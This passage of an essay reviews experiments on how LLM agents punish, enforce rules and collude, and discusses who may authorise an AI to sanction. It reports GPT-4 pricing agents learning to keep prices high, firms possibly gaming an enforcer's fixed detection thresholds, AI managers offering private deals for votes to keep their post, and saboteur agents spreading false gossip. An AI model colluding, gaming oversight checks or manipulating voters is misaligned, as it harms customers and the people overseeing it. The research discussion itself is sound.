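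In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same game with 54 people and five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. They emphasise that the agents responded to both the degree of unfairness and the cost. The two studies don't really conflict, since a model can respond to cost but less than people do.

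The bystanders in *Outraged AI* also rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, from −100 to 100, after seeing the split and again after deciding. When the split was unfair, lower ratings went with more punishment. The correlation was 0.73 for o3-mini and 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, but only 0.19 for people. Ratings also rose more after punishing for all the models except GPT-3.5 than they did for people.

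The researchers then ran the game without the questions about feelings, and both people and models punished less. Punishment fell more in three of the models than in people, and about as much in o3-mini as in people. To check that the extra task wasn't responsible, the researchers had some people solve a maths problem on the same kind of grid instead. Those people punished less than those who had reported their feelings.

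*Outraged AI* treats this as evidence that something like emotion guides the models' decisions. A simpler explanation is that after writing "−80" about a split, a model makes a decision that fits the number. Either way, a marketplace may get harsher penalties if it asks its enforcement system to describe its reaction to a seller's conduct before choosing a penalty.

### Does this make the models retributivists?

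The models' behaviour looks retributive in several ways. Every round had a new pair of players, so the bystander couldn't gain from deterring anyone. The models still punished the unfair act, even at a high price, and reported feeling better afterwards. Someone who believed that unfair people deserve to suffer might do the same.

The models had no use for points, so their willingness to give up 9 of them to punish doesn't show that they valued punishment highly. The human participants did lose money by punishing, but very little, since they received 0.01 yuan for each point they kept. Most retributivists would hesitate to take everything from someone who kept one point too many. The game offered no smaller penalty, so a bystander who cared about proportion would let many of the 16:14 splits pass and punish the 20:10 splits more often. The human participants behaved more like this than the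 models did.

A retributivist would also want to know whether the divider had an excuse. Nobody in the experiment divided the points by mistake or under pressure, so it can't show whether the models would have taken an excuse into account.

The models may simply have learned the rule "punish unfairness" from human writing. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) provides some evidence for this from the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers another, the responder, a share of 100 points, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who refuses a low offer therefore punishes the proposer but gives up the points offered. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a responder who refused received 40 points. A responder who wants as many points as possible should then refuse any offer below 40.

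Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, which left it with 7 and 3 points fewer than if it had refused. People in the ordinary game tend to refuse offers below about a third of the total, so the model seems to have followed the human pattern instead of working out which choice would earn more under the new rules. Only one of the 12 models, a small one trained to reason, switched from refusing to accepting at 40. In the ordinary game, Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 refused nearly every offer, although the offers went up to an equal split of 50. Neither retribution nor deterrence gives a reason to refuse an equal split.

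### Tests that hide the punishment

Researchers can separate the motives for punishment by changing who finds out about it. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, did this with agents built on GPT-4o. An agent watched a player keep all of the $10 he could have shared, and could pay $2 to take $6 from him. In one version, the agent knew its next partner would hear what it had done and then decide how much money to trust it with. In the other, its decision stayed private.

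The agents punished 64.8% of the time in public and 48.9% in private. The gap suggests that they punished partly to gain a good reputation, and Cross and colleagues attribute the private punishment to an intrinsic wish to enforce fairness. That wish could still be retributive or deterrent. The selfish player lost $6 in both versions, so an agent might have wanted to discourage him from acting selfishly again.

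The result also depends on the characters the agents played. Cross and colleagues gave each agent a background and personality because GPT-4o punished every time without them. The 48.9% therefore partly reflects how many of these characters would punish in private.

*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) reports a stricter test, in which people could pay to reduce someone's earnings without that person ever learning of it. Participants often paid, even though a hidden penalty can't deter or teach anyone, which suggests that they wanted some retribution for its own sake. Their stated retributive motives didn't predict how much hidden punishment they chose, which is a reason to be cautious about language models' explanations of their own motives too.

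*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. In its public goods game, an AI manager can punish AI workers. Sometimes everyone sees the penalty and the manager's reasons, sometimes only the target does, and sometimes the target loses tokens without learning who took them or why. But the target always notices the loss, and the experiment measures the workers' honesty, not the manager's motives. When penalties became anonymous, GPT-4o went from breaking none of its promises to breaking 2.4% of them, and Grok 3 went from none to 4.3%. With only five runs of each version, such small differences could easily be due to chance.

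No published experiment seems to have let a language model impose a penalty that its target could never discover. In a good experiment of this kind, punishing would also reduce something the model was trying to gain, such as the profit it had been told to earn. Otherwise, a model might always punish only because it lost nothing by doing so.

### Do models that reason punish less?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares ordinary models with versions that reason at length before answering. In one game, the model has given its partner 50 points and the partner has given nothing back. In another, the model observes one player taking points from a second player, who loses 50 while the taker gains 30. In both games, the model can give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender.

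| Times the model punished, out of 100 | Partner who gave it nothing | Player who took from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 |

The reasoning versions of OpenAI's and Google's models punished less in both games. DeepSeek's reasoning version punished less as the victim but slightly more as a bystander, and so did Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. So reasoning doesn't reliably make models more lenient.

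An AI agent that declines to punish may be acting out of self-interest rather than mercy. In a public goods game, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials and o1 in only 20. Li and Shirado conclude that o1 was following its own economic interest, which in a single game means neither contributing nor paying to punish. An enforcer that did the same would leave punishment to others, which is the second-order free-rider problem.

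GPT-4o rarely punished the partner who had failed to give to it, but almost always punished the player who took points from someone else. We would expect the opposite from a vengeful agent. However, taking was also the worse offence, because it did more damage than the taker gained. GPT-4o may have been responding to the severity of the offence and not to who the victim was.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these games came out between early 2024 and mid-2025. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025. They asked six models and 871 people in the United States about 450 everyday offences. For each offence, respondents judged what a close friend or relative, an acquaintance, and a stranger would do about it, and what each should do.

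People thought that strangers would do nothing in about 60% of cases, compared with 22% for friends and relatives. The models predicted more gossip and confrontation than people did, but the three newest were not uniformly harsh, since they also predicted that strangers would often do nothing. When Rai and colleagues asked what observers *should* do, the models shifted from gossip towards confronting the offender, whereas people still favoured restraint.

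The models here predicted and judged human reactions but did not punish anyone themselves. A model might expect people to confront an offender and still choose not to do so itself. But the results matter for a marketplace that asks a model how its community would want a breach treated, because the answer may be harsher than the community wants. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment in which the leading models of late 2026 can punish.

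### Punishing the generous

Herrmann and colleagues found that punishment can fail if people aim it at cooperators. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested whether language models also punish cooperators. Teo used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models released in 2024, and copied the rules of the human experiment. Four agents played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and in one version each could pay 1 token to remove 3 from another player.

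| Model size (billions of parameters) | Last-round contribution without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment for each extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, the option to punish raised last-round contributions from 3 to around 15 tokens. It lowered Qwen 2.5's contributions at every model size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The models had less room to improve because, without punishment, they already contributed more than people did. But even the size that contributed most was more than 4 tokens below the maximum, and it still contributed less when punishment was allowed.

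A positive number in the last column means that players who contributed more received more punishment. This was clearly the case at three of the six sizes. The largest model instead punished low contributors more, as most people do.

Revenge doesn't explain the pattern. Agents that had lost tokens in one round were hardly more likely to punish in the next, and two of the three sizes that punished generous players already did so in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge. Teo suggests that the agents reacted to whichever contribution stood out. They may also have mistaken punishment points for a reward, like marks for good work.

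Punishing generous agents doesn't fully explain why contributions fell. The 3-billion-parameter model punished high and low contributors about equally, yet its contributions fell the most. Teo varied the name of the penalty, calling it a "deduction", a "fee" or "points", and found no consistent sign that harsher wording reduced contributions. Teo treats the results about who gets punished as provisional because they changed a lot with the wording. The software recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer, so the agents may have punished more than the data show.

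Bin Tareaf ran a very similar game with 12 small and medium-sized open models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and several versions of Qwen. The option to punish significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. The largest drop was more than half of each player's budget. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. Punishment may have discouraged contributions, but falling contributions may also have given the agents more to punish.

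Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never paid to punish anyone, but they probably had no free-riders to punish. Without the punishment option, Qwen3-8B contributed everything and Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half on average, in both the first and last rounds.

These models' behaviour can also depend on trivial details. Bin Tareaf found that Qwen3-14B cooperated 58 percentage points less often in a prisoner's dilemma when the two options appeared in the opposite order. A developer who wants to know whom an enforcer will punish should therefore test it with the exact instructions it will receive and several trivial variations of them.

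### Enforcing bad or pointless rules

Even an agent that punishes exactly those who break a rule can do harm if the rule is bad. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) showed this with simple pricing programs. Two programs set prices over many rounds, and each gradually learned from its profits which prices earned the most, given what both had charged in the previous round. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude, but they learned to charge more than competing firms would.

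To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both returned to roughly the old price over the next few rounds. The retaliation usually made the original cut unprofitable. It was also brief and forgiving, much like the retaliation that works best between players who make mistakes, but here it kept prices high at the customers' expense.

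These programs had learned nothing about fairness or anger from human writing. They punished because punishment had paid in training.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, 2024) found that agents built on GPT-4 also settled on high prices, without the long training that the simpler programs needed. The agents' written plans included concerns about starting a price war. Small changes in wording affected how high prices went, even though neither version of the instructions mentioned collusion.

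In *Spurious Normativity Enhances Learning of Compliance and Enforcement Behavior in Artificial Agents* (2022), Raphael Köster and colleagues studied how simulated agents learn to follow and enforce rules, including rules that benefit nobody. The agents gathered berries, and one kind was poisonous. The poison took effect slowly, so the agents had trouble learning what had harmed them. In some groups, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent who ate it became visibly marked, and others earned a reward for punishing that agent. These groups learned to avoid the poison better because the punishment came sooner than the illness.

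The researchers then also made a harmless berry taboo. The agents enforced this pointless rule just as they enforced the useful one, and the group did better overall. With more violations to punish, the agents learned sooner to enforce rules, which taught others to avoid the poison.

That benefit depends on the agents knowing nothing about enforcement at the start. Their practice also harmed the agents that ate the harmless berry. A marketplace could train its enforcers on simulated sellers instead of inventing rules for real ones.

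## Which enforcement arrangements work among AI agents?

The results of enforcement depend on how the enforcer is trained and also on the arrangement around it, such as who may impose penalties and how quickly they rise. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she reported that the arrangements that lasted usually had graduated sanctions. A farmer who took water out of turn might pay a small fine the first time, and more if he did it again or did it during a drought. A small first penalty shows the offender that someone is watching and reassures everyone else that cheats get caught, without driving away a neighbour who made a mistake or had an emergency. The members usually did the monitoring themselves or hired guards who answered to them.

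Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people would choose to live under sanctions, in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006). In each round of a public goods game, players chose between a group whose members could punish and reward each other and one whose members couldn't. Most players started in the group without sanctions, but by the end about 93% were choosing the group with sanctions, where free-riding had almost disappeared.

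### Language models with the same choice

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave language models this choice. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each copy picked a group and decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pool. The software multiplied each pool by 1.6 and split it equally among the group's members. In the group with sanctions, members could then spend up to 20 more tokens on each other, and each token either added 1 to another member's earnings or removed 3. The agents couldn't talk, and they got new numbers every round, so they couldn't build reputations or retaliate against a particular agent for earlier rounds.

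| Player | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
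| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every ordinary one. In one round, o1-mini explained that it would contribute nothing because its group had no way to enforce cooperation, although it could have joined the group that did. GPT-4o sorted the models' explanations for their choice of group. It found a wish to keep things simple in 27% of the explanations from models of o1-mini's type, compared with less than 1% of those from the models that cooperated.

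People punished more often than they rewarded, whereas all the models preferred rewards. A reward costs the group nothing because it moves a token from one member to another, but each token spent on punishment destroys four in all. At high effort, o3-mini contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens a round if nobody had punished anyone. It earned 37, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o hardly ever punished and earned the most, about 48, though it contributed five tokens less than Llama. The o3-mini and o1-preview figures each come from a single run.

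Llama may not have needed the threat of punishment. Its contributions stayed at about 18.8 when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reduced each punishment from 3 tokens to 1, and they barely fell when punishing became three times as expensive. It may simply contribute generously and tend to choose groups described as having rules. To find out, the researchers would have to assign it to a group without sanctions instead of letting it choose.

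### A ladder of warnings, fines and suspensions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues took penalties out of the agents' hands. In their market with two firms and two goods, an outside enforcer applies a form of graduated sanctions. They wrote its rules in a format that Ostrom helped to devise, in which a rule states who must do what, under which conditions, "or else". The enforcement works as follows:

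1. After each round, the detector calculates how concentrated the market for each good is, by squaring the firms' market shares and adding them up. The result is 0.5 if two firms sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything. It also measures how far each firm specialises in one good, and checks for suspiciously similar or simultaneous decisions.
2. If these figures cross fixed thresholds, the detector opens a case and the controller gives the firm a warning, which costs it nothing.
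3. If the pattern continues, the firm pays a fine. The rate starts at 35% of the round's profit and rises to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200.
4. If the pattern still continues for long enough, the controller suspends the firm, which then produces nothing for several rounds.
5. Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm earns a credit after two clean rounds and can use it to lower its fine by one level, and a longer recovery restores its good standing.

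The researchers compared this with a market that had no rule and one where each firm's instructions included a written ban on collusion. They ran each version 90 times with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the same model for both firms in some runs and different models in others.

| | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
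| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The prohibition alone did little to reduce it, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the prohibition than with no rule.

The enforcer acted in 81 of its 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The firms therefore usually triggered the detector before they changed their behaviour. The software rejected 244 requests for a suspension because the pattern hadn't lasted long enough.

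The fines seem large enough to deter collusion. Suppose each firm can make one good for $40 a unit and the other for $50, with its rival's costs reversed. Under the demand from the earlier experiment that the researchers copied, each firm earns about $1,444 a round by competing, and $1,800 if each makes only its cheaper good and charges the monopoly price. A 35% fine takes $630 of that $1,800, so it cancels the $356 gain from colluding if the enforcer fines at least 57% of collusive rounds. With a 75% fine, the enforcer has to fine only 26% of them, and with a 100% fine, 20%. An enforcer with a rising scale can therefore start with mild fines and still deter a firm that it seldom catches. But a firm that faces a 100% fine keeps nothing from that round, whatever it produces. Its only reason to improve is to return to good standing, so that last step of the ladder matters as much as the fines.

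The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the fines. Every round, each firm also received a notice with its status, the patterns under observation and advice to diversify its production. A language model might follow that advice even if there were no fine for ignoring it. The written prohibition came with no such feedback, so a fairer comparison would include a version with the notices but without the fines.

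The researchers also scored collusion with the same two measures the detector uses, concentration and specialisation. Firms that learn to keep both low will look competitive even if they find another way to keep prices high. Profits fell by 16%, but some of that was the fines themselves, and the main results don't include the prices buyers paid.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds. For example, the enforcer won't let a firm recover until concentration falls to 0.65. With the costs above, each firm would have about 64% of the market for the good it makes more cheaply under competition alone, but it could take 77% and still meet the limit. If both firms did so, the result would count as strong collusion on the study's own scale. The detector might still catch them through its measure of specialisation, unless they learned to game that threshold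 too.

Collusion is also easier between two firms than among many. Idowu and colleagues describe how three French mobile operators avoided competing on cheap plans until a fourth company, Free Mobile, entered in 2012. The three then launched low-cost brands, and no regulator had to fine them. The experimental market didn't allow new firms to enter, so we can't learn from it whether opening the market would have worked better than policing it.

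### Eight arrangements in one market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* compares a similar ladder of penalties with seven other arrangements. Each of its 18 agents, all built on DeepSeek-V3, makes one of three goods and needs the other two. Each agent barters with seven to nine neighbours. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, refuse it, or take the goods and send nothing back. The agents remember how each partner has treated them.

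For 50 rounds, they trade only with each other. Then hostile agents programmed to cheat in every trade start to arrive, until they make up 16 of the 34 agents in the last 50 rounds. The table gives the average honest agent's utility, which is the value of what it consumed minus its costs.

| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
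| Cutting links to bad partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Escalating penalties | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Peer sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

If both sides hand a trade to the mediator, it exchanges the goods on the agreed terms, free of charge, and neither can cheat. The escalating penalties are modelled on the two-firm experiment, with fines of 2, 4 and 6 units and then a three-round suspension. They made no difference before the hostile agents arrived. Afterwards, honest agents under the penalties kept their income, while honest agents with only communication lost some of theirs. The penalties also produced the most equal incomes of all the arrangements.

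Peer sanctions did worst. An agent could spend 1 unit to take 3 from another, and everyone heard about the penalty but not who had imposed it. The study attributes the poor result to the second-order free-rider problem.

That might explain why peer sanctions failed to stop the hostile agents, but it can't explain the first 50 rounds. If nobody had paid to punish anyone, the market should have done about as well as the one with communication only, since the two were otherwise the same. But its agents earned 189, compared with 318 in the communication-only market. Too much punishment would explain this better than too little. Each unit spent on punishment destroys 4 in total, so the whole gap of 129 could be explained if the average agent spent about 32 units over the 50 rounds, or about two units every three rounds. Agents might also have traded less because they feared anonymous penalties.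 The study doesn't report the number of sanctions, which would help settle the question.

Complaints raise the same difficulty. The study suggests that the filing fee and the fine for false complaints deterred agents from using the adjudicator, but an unused adjudicator shouldn't reduce the market's value by a third before any hostile agent has arrived.

Chance may also have played a part, since each arrangement had only one run. In later tests of the mediator, the researchers replaced the programmed cheats with language models instructed to do damage. With the most basic instructions, honest agents ended up with 1,773, 217 more than with the programmed cheats. The study suggests that the replacements gave the others more opportunities to trade, but single runs may vary this much anyway. Escalating penalties beat communication by only 79, which could easily be luck. The gap between the mediator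 and peer sanctions is over ten times as large and much harder to attribute to luck.

The mediator also benefited from its instructions, which told agents that delegating was their strongest tool against cheating and that they should use it with unreliable partners. It couldn't stop gossip from reducing trade. The most damaging saboteurs mentioned a real trade to one honest agent and then suggested that its partner was saving better deals for someone else. Nobody could check this claim, and honest agents' trades with each other fell by 28.5% in the 50 rounds after the saboteurs arrived. Even so, the average honest agent earned 1,350 in total.

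### Mediators and contracts in simpler games

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the same arrangements with six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models played four games in which they could all gain by cooperating but self-interest favoured defection. On the paper's scale, 0% is what players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

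The models reached 7% with no arrangement, 59% when they played repeatedly with the same partner, 70% with a mediator and 80% with contracts. The researchers had proved that all three arrangements could sustain full cooperation among rational players, so the differences between them come from how the models used them.

The mediator's success fits the marketplace result, but the success of contracts doesn't. In these games, a contract is a payment that the players agree on before they choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player might earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose they agree that anyone who defects pays the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so each player does better to cooperate whatever the other does.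 The contract is in effect a fine that both players have accepted and that the software always collects.

The marketplace contracts were much more trouble. Agents had to propose, review and sign one for each deal. They proposed 4,817, refused or ignored 1,448 of them, and broke 21% of those that came due, even though the penalty for a breach was 6 units. A penalty that agents accept once and can't escape seems to work better than one they must negotiate every time and sometimes decide to pay.

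Reputation did poorly in both studies. In *CoopEval*, models that met a new partner each round and could see its record reached only 32%, and more detailed records lowered this to 23%. The models even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record yet. A bad record gave them a reason to defect, and they couldn't refuse a partner. In the marketplace, public scores alone did worse than communication, while scores combined with the power to cut links came second. Information about cheats seems to help agents mainly when they can switch partners.

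Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. Cooperation almost vanished without any arrangement but rose to nearly 100% with repetition, a mediator or contracts, partly because weaker models such as GPT-4o, which often failed to use the mediator, dropped out. This is encouraging for markets in which competition selects the agents. But the games had no outside enforcer and didn't let agents give up some of their own payoff to punish others, so they don't test the ladder or peer sanctions.

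### A manager who can punish

In Seyedin and colleagues' public goods game, one of the five agents was a manager that could spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishments and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent took three from the target or gave it three. Grok 3 cooperated 16% of the time without a manager and 100% of the time with one.

However, the groups with managers could also talk. With talk but no manager, Grok cooperated 95% of the time and contributed 19 of its 20 tokens. Talk alone raised Qwen Plus's cooperation from 0% to 62%, and adding a manager brought it to between 56% and 76%, depending on the kind of manager. Conversation may therefore account for most of the improvement that seems to come from the threat of punishment. The figures are also unstable. Under the same rules, with no talk or manager, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in one set of games and 55.5% in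 another.

Mixed groups are a better test, because all of them could talk. With an elected manager, groups of five different models cooperated 99% to 100% of the time. Without one, the group that excluded Qwen did just as well, but the five that included it cooperated 80.5% to 90% of the time. When Qwen and Grok played together without a manager, both were contributing almost nothing by the last round. But four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent contributing throughout. So a group may be able to manage one free-rider by example and persuasion but need an enforcer for two. However, Seyedin and colleagues ran each group without a manager only twice and counted any contribution above zero as cooperation.

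In another experiment, a manager built on one model was in charge of four workers built on another. The workers cooperated at least 91% of the time in all six model pairings, and no manager ever punished or rewarded a worker. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the workers may have cooperated after talking even without it.

Ostrom's guards answered to the people they watched. Elections were supposed to make these managers accountable in the same way, but they didn't work very well. Groups built on a single model kept their first manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48. When the job came with a salary of 5 tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began offering private deals for votes. An AI enforcer that depends on votes may therefore put some of its effort into keeping its position.

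### When to prevent, exclude or penalise

A mediator works even against agents that no penalty could deter, because it removes the opportunity to cheat. This gave it a large advantage in the marketplace study, where the hostile agents would cheat regardless of the penalty. But prevention requires software that can control everything that matters about a deal. Holding payments until delivery, for example, doesn't stop a seller from delivering a fake. A marketplace would also struggle to prevent two firms from splitting a market, because each firm is allowed to choose its own output and only the pattern over many rounds is suspicious.

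Excluding cheats works best when the other agents still have plenty of honest partners. Cutting links to hostile agents worked in a market with 18 honest agents, but it would probably have worked less well if the hostile agents could have come back under new names. In a market with two firms, exclusion can hurt the buyers it should protect, because suspending one firm for five rounds leaves them facing a monopoly during that time. The enforcer in the two-firm experiment was therefore right to use suspension so rarely.

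Penalties are most useful when software can detect a breach but not prevent it, and when the agent cares about what it would lose. The evidence favours a single enforcer that follows published steps over agents that fine each other. In the marketplace, escalating penalties cost honest agents nothing before there were any cheats, while peer sanctions seem to have cost them 40% of their income. Peer enforcement might still work much better if agents had to show evidence of a breach before they could punish, or if a target could find out who had punished it.

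The experiments also don't show that penalties for AI agents should start small. Both ladders of rising penalties worked better than no penalties, but neither study compared a ladder with a fixed fine. Ostrom's reason for mild first penalties, that the offender may have made a mistake, applies to software too, since an agent may misread a rule and correct itself after one warning. But an agent that can change its name could offend repeatedly and get the mild first penalty each time. A marketplace could test this by using fixed fines for some kinds of goods and rising fines for others, then comparing how often sellers' agents reoffend.

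## Who can give an AI the authority to sanction?

Suppose the marketplace runs that test, finds the fines that work best and builds software that applies them without mistakes. It still has no authority to fine sellers on a rival's site, even if they deserve a fine and it would do a lot of good. Whether a sanction is justified is a separate question from whether a particular enforcer may impose it.

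In *Why Only the State May Inflict Criminal Sanctions*, the legal philosopher Alon Harel (2008) imagines a community where the closest neighbours punish children, because loving parents are too soft. The neighbours might well choose fairer punishments, but Harel suspects many people would still find the idea preposterous, because they think the power to punish a child belongs to its parents.

An AI that judges more accurately than any human is in the same position as the neighbours. Its accuracy is a good reason to give it the job of sanctioning, but someone entitled to assign that job still has to do so.

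### Locke's natural right to punish

John Locke thought that people don't need anyone's permission to punish, at least where there is no government. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he describes a "state of nature" in which a moral law forbids people to harm each other's life, health, liberty or possessions. He argues that this law would be useless if nobody had the right to enforce it, and that everyone has this right because people in this state have equal authority.

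The right to punish extends only as far as reparation and restraint require, and a punisher must follow "calm reason and conscience." Only the injured person has a right to reparation, so an official can pardon a crime but can't waive what the offender owes the victim. By the same reasoning, a marketplace could waive a fraudster's fine but not the refund she owes the buyer.

Locke expected readers to find the doctrine strange, so he asked them by what right a king punishes a foreigner who never accepted the king's laws. He concluded that the king can have no more power over the foreigner than anyone naturally has over anyone else.

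Locke's natural right to punish is hard to extend to an AI because it depends on equality. In the state of nature, a man who punishes unjustly is "answerable for it to the rest of mankind", who may punish him in turn. People can switch an AI off, but it isn't clear that they can hold it to account as an equal. A person can't lend an AI the right either. Locke thinks that people who form a political society give their natural power to punish to the community. Someone whose bicycle is stolen may no longer punish the thief, so he can't authorise his AI agent to empty the thief's bank account.

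Locke also considers the objection that people are biased when they judge their own cases. He agrees and thinks government is the remedy, but not under an absolute monarch, who also judges his own case and whose subjects can't question the result. A marketplace that writes the rule, decides who broke it and keeps the fine has a similar problem, although its sellers can usually leave.

### Punishment as a message

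If everyone starts with the same right to punish, the choice of enforcer depends only on who would do it best. Volokh (2026) calls this the "interchangeability assumption" and attributes it to Locke's followers, who apply it to public services in general. Harel rejects it for criminal punishment because he thinks punishment is a message whose meaning depends on who sends it.

This view of punishment goes back to Joel Feinberg. According to Wringe's *Rethinking Expressive Theories of Punishment*, Feinberg thought the standard definition, hard treatment by an authority for breaking a rule, left out what makes punishment morally troubling. For Feinberg, punishment is also a "conventional device" for expressing resentment and disapproval, either the punisher's own or that of the people "in whose name" the punisher acts. *Punishment as Language* (Primoratz, 1989) treats Feinberg's paper as one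 of the main versions of this view.

Feinberg described several things that such a message can do. When several people are under suspicion, punishing the guilty one clears the rest. If a military pilot shoots down another country's plane without orders, his government can disavow the attack by punishing him. His neighbours couldn't do that by locking him in a cellar, however angry they were, because they don't speak for the government.

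Antony Duff thinks punishment should address its message mainly to the offender. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sees punishment as a kind of secular penance, in which the burden keeps the offender's attention on what he did and gives him a way to apologise. Duff insists that the offender must be free to remain unpersuaded. Critics reply that a forced apology isn't worth much, that a liberal state shouldn't try to improve its citizens' characters, and that a conviction could convey the message without a further burden. Wringe thinks the public is the more important audience, which makes it easier to explain why courts announce their sentences openly.

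### Harel's argument against private punishment

Thorburn, in *Judgment, Communication, and Coercion*, sets out how Harel develops the argument in a later book:

1. Criminal punishment has to express condemnation.
2. Condemnation works only if it comes from someone whose judgement the offender has reason to respect. Otherwise the "sanction" is just an act of violence.
3. For crimes, only the state has that position.
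4. The state can act only through people, and a person acts for the state only if elected offices can direct the work down to the last detail.
5. Private contractors fill the gaps in their contracts with their own reasoning, so what they do to offenders isn't fully the state's act.

Dorfman and Harel (2012) conclude in *The Case Against Privatization* that a private body can conform to the state's orders without carrying them out, so the force it uses doesn't condemn anyone.

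Harel's test depends on how someone works, and he accepts that even a private employee could pass it in principle. Under this test, the more judgement an AI exercises, the harder it is to say that its verdict is the state's. The Controller in the two-firm market applied published rules with very little discretion, so it deferred to its rule-makers more completely than most prison guards could. But a language model that decides whether a seller meant to deceive has to fill gaps as a contractor does, and it fills them partly with dispositions that a private developer trained into it.

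Thorburn accepts Harel's conclusion but thinks the argument fails. Governments hire advertising firms to tell people to stop smoking, and nobody doubts that the message is the government's. Private people may also condemn criminals as much as they like, but they may not lock them up. Thorburn therefore thinks the state's special role concerns the hard treatment and not the message. *Punishment, Schpunishment* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2015) also objects that even if only public officials could truly punish, we would still need to know why truly punishing is worth more than whatever private prisons might do better.

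Thorburn's own argument starts from the republican idea that a free person is nobody's subject. A slave with a kind owner is unfree because the owner could become cruel at any time. If private people could decide when to take someone's liberty or property, everyone would depend on their goodwill in the same way. The state may interfere with these rights only when it acts as the state and for a public purpose, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate.

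On this view, a marketplace may close a fraudster's account, since nobody has a basic right to sell there, but it may not seize her other savings. However, a seller who earns her whole living on one site depends in practice on the operator's goodwill, and republicans should worry about her even while the operator treats her well.

### Can a machine condemn anyone?

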